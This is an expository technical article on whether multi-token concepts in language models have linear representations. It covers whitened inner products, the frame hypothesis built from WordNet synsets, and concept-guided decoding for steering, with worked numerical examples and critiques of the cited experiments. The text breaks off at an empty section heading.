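# Linear representations of multi-token concepts in language models and their use for steering

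## Tokens, vectors and what it means for a concept to be linear

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Many concepts that people recognise in text, such as sex, tense, sentiment and the language of a sentence, seem to correspond to directions in the space of those vectors. The general claim that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Where it holds, one vector is enough to detect a concept inside a model, and may be enough to steer the text towards or away from it. The theory behind the hypothesis covers concepts that appear in a single token, the unit of text a model reads and writes, but most words, names and phrases take two or more tokens in a fixed order. Whether these multi-token concepts also have linear representations, and whether their vectors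 can reliably control text, are newer and less settled questions.

The idea is older than today's models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The pattern did not hold consistently across analogies. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. They also count five papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

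### One sentence through the model

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) used the prompt "Long live the" on LLaMA-2, a model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a fixed input vector, called the embedding, for each one. Each layer then adds to the vector at every position. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. The running total at a position after a given layer is called the hidden state.

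After the last layer, the hidden state at "the" holds whatever the model will use to choose the next token. Each token y in the vocabulary has a fixed unembedding vector, γ(y). The model multiplies it with the last hidden state, λ(x), to get a score for that token (its logit), and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

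It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The dot in that formula is an inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, (2, 1)·(3, −1) = 6 − 1 = 5. The inner product is zero when the vectors are at right angles. A direction is a vector without regard to its length, so (1, 2) and (3, 6) have the same direction. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether the states carry some piece of information. A linear probe only computes one inner product and compares it with a threshold. Activation steering is an intervention in which researchers add a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and see how the text changes.

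When a steering vector is added in a middle layer, all the later layers act on it, so its effect on the logits is hard to work out exactly. The Jacobian J gives a first approximation. It is a table of the rates at which each logit changes with each entry of the hidden state. If raising the seventh entry by 0.01 raises the logit of "queen" by 0.03, the cell for that pair holds 3. For a small steering vector v, multiplying J by v predicts the change in all the logits at once, Δz ≈ Jv. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses this approximation to analyse steering.

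### Concepts as differences between pairs of tokens

Park and colleagues build their formal account on counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ in only one respect. The concept male⇒female has the pairs (king, queen) and (actor, actress), and English⇒French has (April, avril). The second word is what the output would have been if that one factor had been different and everything else the same. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Sex and language are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, since both change the language of the word.

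A concept W has a linear representation at the output if the difference γ(second word) − γ(first word) points the same way for all its pairs. In practice the differences only roughly agree, so Park and colleagues average them over the n pairs:

γ_W = (1/n) Σ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))]

They then rescale the result, since only its direction matters. The connection with reading a concept takes one line. In the ratio of two probabilities the denominators cancel, which leaves

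log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

So if the pair differences lie along γ_W, the single number λ(x)·γ_W measures how far a prompt favours the female word of any pair.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives two further conditions for a steering vector: adding it must raise the probability of the concept, and it must leave the probability of every causally separable concept unchanged. Adding γ_W itself satisfies the first condition but will often violate the second. Ordinary angles between unembedding vectors don't help either, because training does not fix them. Stretching and shearing all the unembedding vectors, while applying a compensating change to the hidden states, produces a model with identical probabilities but different angles.

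Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product under which causally separable concepts stand at right angles. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. (Learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man.) This narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they take the simplest:

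⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula amounts to multiplying both vectors by the inverse square root of that matrix, a step that statisticians call whitening, and then taking their ordinary inner product. The vector for steering follows directly:

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W

The table below gives the unembedding vectors for an example with four tokens in two dimensions. Both male–female pairs differ by (1, 0), and both lower–upper case pairs differ by (1, 1). The ordinary inner product of these two concept vectors is 1, so they are not at right angles. The covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The whitened inner product is then (4, −4)·(1, 1) = 0, as it should be, and the steering vector for male⇒female is (4, −4). The example starts from a last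 hidden state of (−1, −1) and adds either half of that steering vector, (2, −2), or twice the plain difference, (2, 0).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Probability before | After adding (2, −2), along λ_W | After adding (2, 0), along γ_W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 64.4% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| queen | (1, 0) | 23.7% | 64.4% | 36.6% |
| King | (1, 1) | 8.7% | 3.2% | 13.4% |
| Queen | (2, 1) | 3.2% | 8.7% | 36.6% |

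Both additions raise the combined total for the two female words from 27% to 73%. The steering vector leaves the capitalised words at 12%, while the plain difference raises them to 50%, an unwanted side effect.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, using 4 to 63 word pairs for each. They estimated each concept's direction with one pair left out and checked whether that pair lined up with the direction better than random word pairs do. It did for every concept except thing⇒part ("bus", "seats"). The French⇒Spanish direction, which they built from word pairs alone, also separated the hidden states of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male⇒female direction did not. When they added increasing amounts of the male⇒female steering vector after the prompt "Long live the", "queen" became the top prediction for the next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

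Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Park and colleagues add the steering vector after the last layer, so no later layer processes it before the scores are computed. The log-odds of "King" against "king" therefore shift by the steering strength times λ_W·(γ(King) − γ(king)), whatever the prompt. A flat line in that experiment shows only that the two vectors are orthogonal, which had already been measured. Orthogonality is also easy to obtain. Satvik Golechha and co-authors, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that it occurs "practically everywhere", even where it should not, and Lee and colleagues point out that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability. The related concepts English⇒French and French⇒German do support the account, because they overlap more under the whitened inner product than under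 the ordinary one. The agreement of the left-out pairs is the strongest finding, because random pairs do not show it.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers some theory on why such directions form. It models a prompt as settling some yes-or-no concepts and leaving others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves sex open. The paper proves that if a network has learned the right odds for an open concept, and those odds do not depend on the other concepts, the difference vectors for that concept are parallel, except in a part of the space that the proof does not cover. In a simplified version of the training problem, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, pushes the difference vectors towards being parallel even without that condition.

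### Three claims with one name

"Linear representation" can mean that counterfactual pairs share a direction among the unembedding vectors, that a linear probe recovers the concept from hidden states, or that adding a direction to the hidden states changes the concept in the text without changing anything else. Park and colleagues prove that these three properties are connected at the last layer. Most practical work uses middle layers, however, and two papers from September 2026 show why the connection does not extend to them.

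The survey by Lee and colleagues points out that the proofs and the experiments concern different layers. The proofs start from the formula that multiplies a hidden state by the unembedding vectors, which describes only the last layer. Experiments tend to find that probing and steering work best around the middle layers; one study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, found the peak at layer 15 of 28. Nobody has explained this mismatch. A result for the last layer therefore does not justify a method that works on layer 15, though papers often cite it as if it did.

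Lee and colleagues also separate the formation of a representation from its use. A successful probe shows that the information is linearly represented, but later layers may not use it. Adding a vector v to the hidden state and observing that the state now scores higher on v doesn't show use either, because adding v always raises that score by the squared length of v, whatever the model then writes. Even the claim about formation depends on how the concept is worded. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white stones were 62–75% accurate, while probes for "mine" against "yours" were 99% accurate. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim must specify the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset, and whether it concerns formation or use.

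*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through geometry. A steering vector is a displacement from one hidden state to another, while a probe is a rule that turns a hidden state into a number. Both are lists of the same length, and researchers routinely swap them or measure the angle between them, but they respond in opposite ways to a change of coordinates. Suppose the displacement and the probe are both (1, 1), and someone rewrites the model so that the first coordinate is ten times larger, with later layers adjusted to match. The displacement becomes (10, 1), but the probe has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings as before. The two vectors are now about 79 degrees apart, even though the model behaves identically. Linking them requires a choice of inner product, which the whitened inner product provides at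 the output. Similarly, hidden states at layers 10 and 20 have the same number of entries, but that alone is no reason to think a direction means the same thing in both layers.

The claims can still both hold in particular cases, and researchers can measure when they do. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how well a concept can be read from a middle layer through the model's own output step. Across 24 families of concepts in five models, that score correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Steering with a simple difference vector failed when only a non-linear probe could detect the concept in a layer.

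### Difference of means and trained probes

Middle layers have no unembedding vectors to subtract, so researchers estimate a concept vector from examples. They run texts with and without the concept through the model and record the hidden states at one layer. The simpler method is to subtract the average hidden state without the concept (μ₀) from the average with it (μ₁), giving Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if the texts come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in a pair share. The other method is to train a probe, usually by logistic regression, and use its weights as the direction.

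The two directions differ because a probe accounts for the spread within each class. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses a probe with an explicit formula, the Fisher discriminant, w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within a class and Δμ is the difference between the class means. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by (1, 1), and within each class the first coordinate has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, with no correlation. The probe then points along (0.25, 1), which gives less weight to the noisier coordinate and so separates the classes better. The step that moves a hidden state from where false statements lie to where true ones lie is still (1, 1).

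Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions between these two ends and tested them all in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that probed best in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference itself, but this gain shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched.

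Shafran and Geva found the same tendency with trained probes, across four other models and 50 concepts. A step along a mean difference had 26.4% more capacity to move the model's output than a step of the same length along a probe. When they restricted the probes to directions that the output is sensitive to, median steering improved by 17–118%, and detection got only 3% worse.

Steering with means is not always best. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a variant of the mean-difference direction separated the classes best but steered badly, causing refusals and repetition, while the average of four trained probes steered effectively. Sometimes the choice hardly matters, because the two methods give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them by cosine similarity, which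 is 1 for identical directions, and found 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion. For honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more, the similarity fell to 0.80.

### Words that have no vector

The formal account depends entirely on γ(y), which is defined only for tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so there is no γ(princess), and Park and colleagues left out word pairs containing split words. They could not avoid the opposite problem, that a token can be both a whole word and the start of other words. For example, the French words "bas" and "est" are tokens that also begin "basalt" and "estuary", so each token's vector has to serve for both uses. Split words also appear in the steering results. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", adding the male⇒female vector at medium strength made "em" the most likely next token, presumably as the start of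 "emperor".

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, add that some concepts have no token pair at all. For example, no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Even good pairs are ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in sex, in first letter and in rank in a pack of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead use differences between the hidden states for contrasting prompts. This removes the need for a token pair, but it also loses the formula that links a concept's vector to the probability of a word. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal".

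That formula fails for a split word in a specific way. Suppose a prompt x could continue with "queen" or with "princess". The model has to write "prin" first and then, from a new hidden state, "cess", so that

log [P(princess | x) / P(queen | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(prin) − γ(queen)) + log P(cess | x, prin).

The first term is still an inner product with a fixed difference of vectors. The second depends on a hidden state that the model computes only after writing "prin", so in general it cannot be written as an inner product of λ(x) with a fixed vector. Each further token in a longer name adds another such term. The proposal to represent a word by a frame, the ordered list of its tokens' unembedding vectors, is an attempt to address this problem.

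## The frame hypothesis: a word as an ordered list of token vectors

The single-token theory covers very few words. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, counted the tokens in every entry of the Open Multilingual WordNet, a collaborative database that groups words from many languages by meaning. In most language models, less than 1% of the entries are single tokens. Some concepts have no single-token word. The words for "vegetarian", for example, include "meatless" and "herbivore", which both take several tokens.

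Valois and colleagues propose that a model represents a word as a frame, which is an ordered list of linearly independent vectors, one per token. (Vectors are linearly independent if none of them equals a sum of multiples of the others.) A frame takes the form of a matrix whose columns are the unembedding vectors of the word's tokens, in order:

W = (γ(w₁) γ(w₂) … γ(wₜ))

If each token vector has 4,096 numbers, a two-token word becomes a table with 4,096 rows and two columns. Building the table requires no training or text, because the tokenizer splits the word and the model's output layer provides the vectors. Valois and colleagues first subtract the vocabulary's average vector from every token vector, since some tokens, such as padding, carry no meaning.

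Averaging a word's token vectors into one vector would be simpler, but it loses their order. Google's Gemma 2 models split "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad", so both words have the same average.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make the same point about numbers, noting that the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 have the same sum in any order. They favour an older, well-studied remedy, the tensor product representation. It gives each position its own vector, multiplies every entry of an item's vector by every entry of its position's vector to produce a table, and adds the tables for all the items together. If the vector for position 1 is (1, 0) and the vector for position 2 is (0, 1), the result for a two-token word is exactly the word matrix, so a frame is a simple case of a tensor product representation.

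### Comparing two words

To compare two words, Valois and colleagues multiply the first vector of one by the first vector of the other, the second by the second, and so on until the shorter word runs out. They add up these products and divide by the square root of the product of the two lengths, counted in tokens:

ρ(A, B) = Σⱼ ⟨aⱼ, bⱼ⟩ / √(t_A · t_B)

The angle brackets stand for the whitened inner product of the single-token theory. Each token vector has length 1, so a word has a correlation of 1 with itself. The correlation formula comes from applying the law of cosines to the squared distance between two frames, t_A + t_B − 2Σⱼ⟨aⱼ, bⱼ⟩.

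The table below applies the formula to tokens whose vectors are at right angles to each other. The product of two token vectors is then 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The frame correlation therefore depends on how many tokens the words share in the same position, while the cosine similarity of the averaged vectors depends on how many they share in any position. Only the splits of "admit" and "mitad" come from Gemma 2; the other splits are illustrations.

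| Pair of words | Cosine of the averages | Frame correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ad+mit, mit+ad | 1 | 0 |
| ad+mit, ad+venture | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ad, ad+min+istr+ator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| car, car+pet | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| car, motor+car | 0.71 | 0 |

The first row supports frames, and the last two rows show their weakness. "Motorcar" is a synonym of "car" and "carpet" is not, yet "car" has a much higher frame correlation with "carpet". The same problem affects an example from Valois and colleagues, who point out that "meat", "meatless" and "meatball" are distinct frames despite their common token. That is true, but if the splits are "meat", "meat+less" and "meat+ball", then "meatless" has a correlation of 0.71 with "meat", 0.5 with "meatball" and 0 with "herbivore".

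The tensor product version allows a compromise because its position vectors need not be at right angles. If the vectors for positions 1 and 2 have an inner product of 0.5, a token that appears in position 1 of one word and position 2 of the other counts half as much as one that appears in the same position in both. The correlation of "car" with "motorcar" then rises from 0 to 0.35, and that of "admit" with "mitad" rises from 0 to 0.5, while that of "car" with "carpet" stays at 0.71.

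Real token vectors are not exactly at right angles, so words without a common token can still correlate. Valois and colleagues expect a value near 1 for "yes" and "yeah", near 0 for "yes" and "bubble", and below 0 for "yes" and "no". The negative value for opposites is doubtful. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same whitening to single-token emotion words and found that the words for joy were spread around zero on the direction for sadness, as unrelated words would be.

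### Why match by position?

There is a good reason to match by position when comparing a word with the model's hidden states. For "princess", split into "prin" and "cess", the log-probability after a prompt x is a sum over the two tokens:

log P(princess | x) = λ(x)·γ(prin) + λ(x, prin)·γ(cess) − log Z₁ − log Z₂

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums that turn scores into probabilities at each step. The first two terms multiply the columns of the word's frame, position by position, with the hidden states from which the model writes those tokens. Valois and colleagues rely on this kind of match when they use frames to guide text. It still doesn't give "princess" a fixed direction in λ(x), but it does pair each token's vector with the right hidden state.

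No such reason applies when comparing two words, because nothing in the model's computation pairs the first token of "car" with the first token of "motorcar", and the tokens may mean nothing on their own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht et al.) gives the example of "northeastern", which a tokenizer might split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The first column of its frame would then be the vector for "n", which would be compared with the vector for whatever token a synonym starts with. Models also handle unusual splits of a familiar word, even though each split gives the word a different frame.

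Valois and colleagues deal with irrelevant parts of token vectors by averaging. They assume that each token vector is a weighted sum of concept vectors, with far more concepts than dimensions. If many tokens share one concept, the average should keep that concept while the rest cancels out, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n for n tokens. The argument requires every token to carry the shared meaning to some degree, which is plausible for whole words such as "queen" and "woman", but not for the "n" of "northeastern".

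### Concept Frames from synonym sets

The words to average come from WordNet, which groups words and phrases that share a meaning into sets called synsets. The synset car.n.01, for the first meaning of "car" as a noun, contains "car", "auto" and "automobile", and the multilingual version adds equivalents such as the Spanish "coche" and "automóvil". Words appear in their dictionary form, and a word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. Valois and colleagues built over 100,000 concepts from more than 50 million words this way, with much less work than writing word pairs by hand.

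Park and colleagues had already used WordNet for over 900 concepts, but they used single tokens and grouped them differently. Their set for "mammal" contains the tokens that name mammals, such as "dog" and "cats", while a synset for "mammal" contains only words that mean "mammal". Synsets are therefore smaller, which makes averages over them noisier.

The Concept Frame of a synset is the frame with the smallest total squared distance to the frames of its words. To find it, Valois and colleagues pad the shorter words with columns of zeros, add up the matrices, and look for the frame that lines up best with the whitened sum. This is known as the Procrustes problem, which Peter Schönemann solved in 1966. His solution factorises the sum into UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and Σ holds only stretching factors. Dropping Σ leaves the Concept Frame:

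S = UVᵀ

Suppose a synset contains "admit" (ad+mit), the Spanish "admitir" (ad+mit+ir) and "concede" (con+cede), and all the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The first column of the sum is 2·ad + con, the second is 2·mit + cede, and the third is ir. These columns are also at right angles, so we only have to scale them to length 1 by dividing the first two by √5. The table gives the correlations of five words with this Concept Frame.

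| Word | In the synset? | Correlation with the Concept Frame |
|---|---|---|
| ad+mit+ir | yes | 0.93 |
| ad+mit | yes | 0.73 |
| ad | no | 0.52 |
| con+cede | yes | 0.37 |
| ad+venture | no | 0.37 |

"Concede" belongs to the synset but scores the same as "adventure", which does not belong, and lower than "ad". "Admitir" ranks first largely because it is the longest word. It alone fills the third column, which counts as much as each of the other two. Similarly, a one-token word cannot score above 0.5 against a Concept Frame with four columns, however typical of the concept it is.

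Unequal scores matter for steering. Park and colleagues prove that if "animal" has a perfect linear representation, every token for an animal has the same inner product with the "animal" vector. If "dog" had a larger inner product than "cat", pushing a model towards "animal" would also make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". The Concept Frame in the example has this fault, since pushing towards it would favour "admitir" over "concede".

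### Forced right angles

The columns of the Procrustes solution UVᵀ are always at right angles, although the columns of a word frame only have to be linearly independent. Making the columns orthogonal usually changes their directions only slightly. For example, if two columns of the sum have equal lengths and are 60 degrees apart, the solution turns each by 15 degrees.

The method fails when two columns of the sum are the same. Suppose a concept has only one word, which the tokenizer splits into "bon" and "bon". The columns of the Concept Frame are then (bon + f)/√2 and (bon − f)/√2, where f can be any direction perpendicular to "bon". The word's correlation with its own concept is then 0.71 instead of 1.

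Valois and colleagues use the Procrustes problem because it has an exact solution that takes a single factorisation. Without the condition that the columns be orthogonal, the solution would be even simpler, and each column of the Concept Frame would be the sum of the vectors at that position, scaled to length 1.

The condition does more harm when Valois and colleagues subtract concepts. For a contrast such as woman against man, they subtract one Concept Frame from the other and take the frame closest to the difference, again by dropping the stretching factors. This extends the single-token difference γ(woman) − γ(man). But the difference between "chair+woman" and "chair+man" is zero in the first column and γ(woman) − γ(man) in the second. The closest frame still needs a first column of length 1, so the method fills it with an arbitrary direction. Concept Frames built from many words will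 rarely share a column, but the same step can still scale up a small, noisy difference until it counts as much as a large one.

The paper supports this construction with a proof that the difference frame approximates the direction of the shortest path between the two concepts at the path's midpoint. But the path in the proof only recombines the columns of the first frame, so it can reach the second frame only if both frames span the same subspace. Two separate concepts in thousands of dimensions will almost never do so. Taking the frame nearest to a difference is still a reasonable definition, but the proof adds little support for it.

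### Are words really frames?

Valois and colleagues first tested whether the token vectors of real words are linearly independent, which means that a matrix with those vectors as its columns has full rank. They computed the rank for WordNet entries in the languages that each model supports, using the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families. Ranks were close to the maximum for entries of up to three or four tokens. They were lower for longer entries, which are mostly compound names and expressions, and they fell fastest in Phi 3. Among words alone, over 99% had full rank. The later experiments used entries of at most four tokens, to stay within the range where the theory applies.

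This result is almost guaranteed. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in size, and a few such vectors are linearly independent with probability 1. A model with random, untrained output vectors would pass the test, so full rank isn't evidence about what a model has learned. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that untrained vectors even reproduce the right angles that Park and colleagues reported for WordNet categories. Valois and colleagues, whose mathematics requires full rank, note that the high dimension makes this assumption easy to satisfy.

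If a word repeats a token, its matrix has two identical columns and cannot have full rank in any model. Longer entries have more chances to repeat a token, which may partly explain why they lack full rank. Valois and colleagues suggest that Phi 3's exceptions to full rank arise because a high proportion of its entries have many tokens.

The full-rank requirement is meant to give each word a unique representation. If a word's token vectors were linearly dependent, the argument goes, deleting some of them would leave a second representation of the same word. But an ordered list of vectors is already unique as long as no two different tokens have the same vector. The correlation formula also works as well for "bon+bon", whose two vectors are identical, as for any other word.

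In a tensor product representation, the position vectors must be linearly independent, but the items can repeat. Zhang and McCoy tested this kind of representation on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, in which a number can occur twice. They trained an encoder to reconstruct a network's hidden state from the numbers and their positions. When they replaced the real hidden state with the reconstruction, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. They also applied the method to simple sentences in three large language models, with subject, verb and object as the positions. It accounted for over 60% of the variation in the hidden state at the final full stop.

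Those experiments compare a proposed structure with hidden states that a model computes. The rank test and the other two tests of frames below use only the fixed output vectors, without running any text through the model. These three tests can show that frames are a workable way to organise the output vectors, but not that a model represents words as frames while it reads or writes.

### The argument from useless tokens

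Valois and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that no token's vector can be a multiple of another's. If one were, they say, the model would give the same one of the two tokens the higher probability in every context. The other would never be the best choice, and training would not produce such a token.

The first step is wrong as stated. Suppose b = 2a. Then which vector has the larger inner product with the hidden state depends on the sign of those products. If the inner product is 3 for a, it is 6 for b, but if it is −3 for a, it is −6 for b.

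A weaker version of the argument holds because Valois and colleagues subtracted the vocabulary average, which makes the scores of all tokens add up to zero for every hidden state. Whenever a and b both score below zero, some third token must score above zero. So a can score higher than b, but it can never be the most likely token overall. This works only if b is a positive multiple of a. If b = −a, either token can be the most likely one in some contexts.

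Even the repaired argument would not establish full rank for words of three or more tokens, as Valois and colleagues acknowledge. For example, none of the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) is a multiple of another, but the third is the sum of the first two, so the three are linearly dependent.

They also write that training gives the space of words the structure of a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether tokens lie on a manifold in GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They counted the tokens within a given distance of each token. On a smooth, gently curved manifold, this count should grow with distance at a steady rate that depends on the local dimension. In all four models, the rate changed abruptly around some tokens, many of them word fragments, and the test rejected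 the hypothesis there.

The two papers don't contradict each other. Robinson and colleagues studied where the input vectors of actual tokens lie, while frames use the output vectors. The frame theory refers to the set of all full-rank matrices of a given size, which is a manifold independently of any trained model.

### Do words match their concepts?

In the second test, Valois and colleagues projected the frame of each word onto the Concept Frame of its synset. A projection is a correlation without the normalisation for length. The projections were positive in all the model families, while those of random frames were near zero.

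Random frames are a weak comparison, because each Concept Frame was computed from the same words it was tested on. Take a Concept Frame computed from n unrelated words of equal length, with all token vectors at right angles to each other. Each word has a correlation of 1/√n with that frame, which is 0.5 for four words and 0.32 for ten, while a new random frame has a correlation near zero. The test would therefore give a positive result even for words with no common meaning.

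A reader's comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises the same objection to plots of WordNet categories. The post itself includes plots for made-up categories of unrelated objects, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and they look much the same as the plot for animals. The remedy is to leave out the word under test when computing the concept, as the original experiments with single-token pairs did.

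The third test compares frames with averaged vectors on words containing tokens such as "ism", "ment" and "ship", which many unrelated words share. "Ism" is part of "criticism", "realism" and "journalism", so its vector mixes several meanings and adds noise to any average that includes it. Valois and colleagues selected the synsets that contain words with these tokens and computed the correlations between words and concepts with both methods. The correlations were generally higher with frames, although some concepts still had low correlations with their own words.

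This test is more useful than the other two because it includes a rival method, but each word again contributes to its own concept. The two sets of correlations may also be on different scales. Valois and colleagues describe the problem with averaging as concepts that don't correlate with the tokens they were built from. If they scored the averages token by token, the comparison favored frames. For example, with three unrelated two-token words whose token vectors are all at right angles, each word has a correlation of 0.58 with the Concept Frame, while each token has a correlation of only 0.41 with the average of all six tokens.

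A good concept vector should also have low correlations with words outside the concept, and none of the three tests measures this for real words. Shared endings are a likely source of false matches. If two words are split as "critic+ism" and "real+ism", their shared ending alone gives them a frame correlation of about 0.5. Putting "ism" in its own column keeps it from affecting the first column, but it still counts for half of the comparison.

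Valois and colleagues attribute some of the low correlations to WordNet, whose relations between words may not match those inside a model. They suggest that concepts defined from a model's activations could be much more precise, though harder to obtain. Independent evidence suggests that WordNet and models' internal relations match at least broadly. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found that the main axes of variation among word vectors separate the branches of WordNet's hierarchy, from the coarsest divisions to the finest, and that this pattern extends to large language models. The paper traces the pattern to how often words appear near each other and finds that it doesn't depend on concept directions being exactly at right angles.

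In their survey, Lee and colleagues list the frame paper among the works that assume linear representations to justify a method, rather than those that test for them. The rank and correlation results fit that description, so the stronger evidence for frames has to come from using them to guide text generation.

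## Choosing each next token by its fit to a concept

If models do represent words as frames, frames should be useful for controlling text. Valois and colleagues try this with Top-k Concept-Guided Decoding. Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, while top-k sampling draws at random from the k most likely ones. Concept-guided decoding starts from the same k tokens but picks the one that best fits a Concept Frame, the average frame of the words for a concept. The method leaves the model unchanged and needs no training.

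Each new token takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the text so far and list the k most likely next tokens.
2. Append each candidate to the text separately and run the model on all k continuations.
3. For each continuation, collect the final-layer hidden states at the most recent positions, as many as the Concept Frame has columns. This matrix is the Feature Frame.
4. Compute the frame correlation between each Feature Frame and the Concept Frame, and keep the candidate with the highest value.

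For a Concept Frame S with two columns, the Feature Frame of a candidate c consists of the hidden state before c and the hidden state after it, and the rule is

H(x, c) = (λ(x) λ(x, c)),  next token = the c among the top k with the largest ρ(S, H(x, c)).

Valois and colleagues illustrate the rule with the prompt "I like", for which the three most likely next words are "beef", "football" and "fruits". Guidance towards "vegetarian" should select "fruits". The table below adds invented numbers and a fourth candidate. With two columns in each frame, the correlation is the sum of the two products divided by √(2·2), which is 2.

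| Candidate | Probability | Product with column 1 | Product with column 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beef | 40% | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| football | 25% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| fruits | 15% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| leaf | 1% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

With k = 1, "beef" is the only candidate, so the method is the same as greedy decoding. With k = 2 it chooses "football", which has nothing to do with vegetarianism but fits slightly better than "beef". With k = 3 it chooses "fruits", and with k = 4 it chooses "leaf", a poor continuation of "I like". The probabilities only determine which tokens are candidates, so the method can choose "leaf" at 1% over "beef" at 40%.

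This does the most damage where only one token is right, as in the middle of a word. Suppose the model has written "herb" and gives "ivore" a probability of 98%. With k = 3, the two other candidates have at most 2% between them, but either will be chosen, and break the word, if it has a higher correlation. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), a paper on models that take images as well as text, similarly warns that the score of a partial text can mislead if the text stops at an arbitrary token, such as halfway through a word.

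The method also needs more computation, because it runs the model k times for each output token instead of once. Listing the next candidates takes no extra run, since the winning run already supplies them. A 200-token answer with k = 3 takes about 600 runs. The k runs for one token don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel, and the delay may grow less than the computation does.

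### What the correlation compares

The products with column 1 are identical in the table because a language model computes the hidden state at each position only from that position and the earlier ones. Appending a candidate therefore does not change the earlier hidden states, and the Feature Frames of the k candidates differ only in their last column. The rule as published thus amounts to comparing the newest hidden state with the last column of the Concept Frame.

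That column summarizes the concept poorly. Shorter words are padded with zeros on the right, so the column comes almost entirely from the longest words in the set. If the words for "vegetarian" have between one and four tokens, the choice depends mainly on the fourth tokens of the four-token words. Every word contributes to the first column, but that column cannot change the ranking of the candidates. Padding on the left would line up the last tokens of all the words and avoid this problem.

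The model also multiplies the newest hidden state with the unembedding vectors to score the token after the candidate. (The published correlation adds whitening, so it does not match these scores exactly.) The method therefore tends to favour candidates after which the model would readily write a word for the concept, or the end of one. These candidates may not be the ones that fit the concept best. If "woman" were the only word in the concept, "pregnant" would probably score higher than "woman", because "woman" often follows "pregnant" and rarely follows itself.

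### Two contrasts in eight languages

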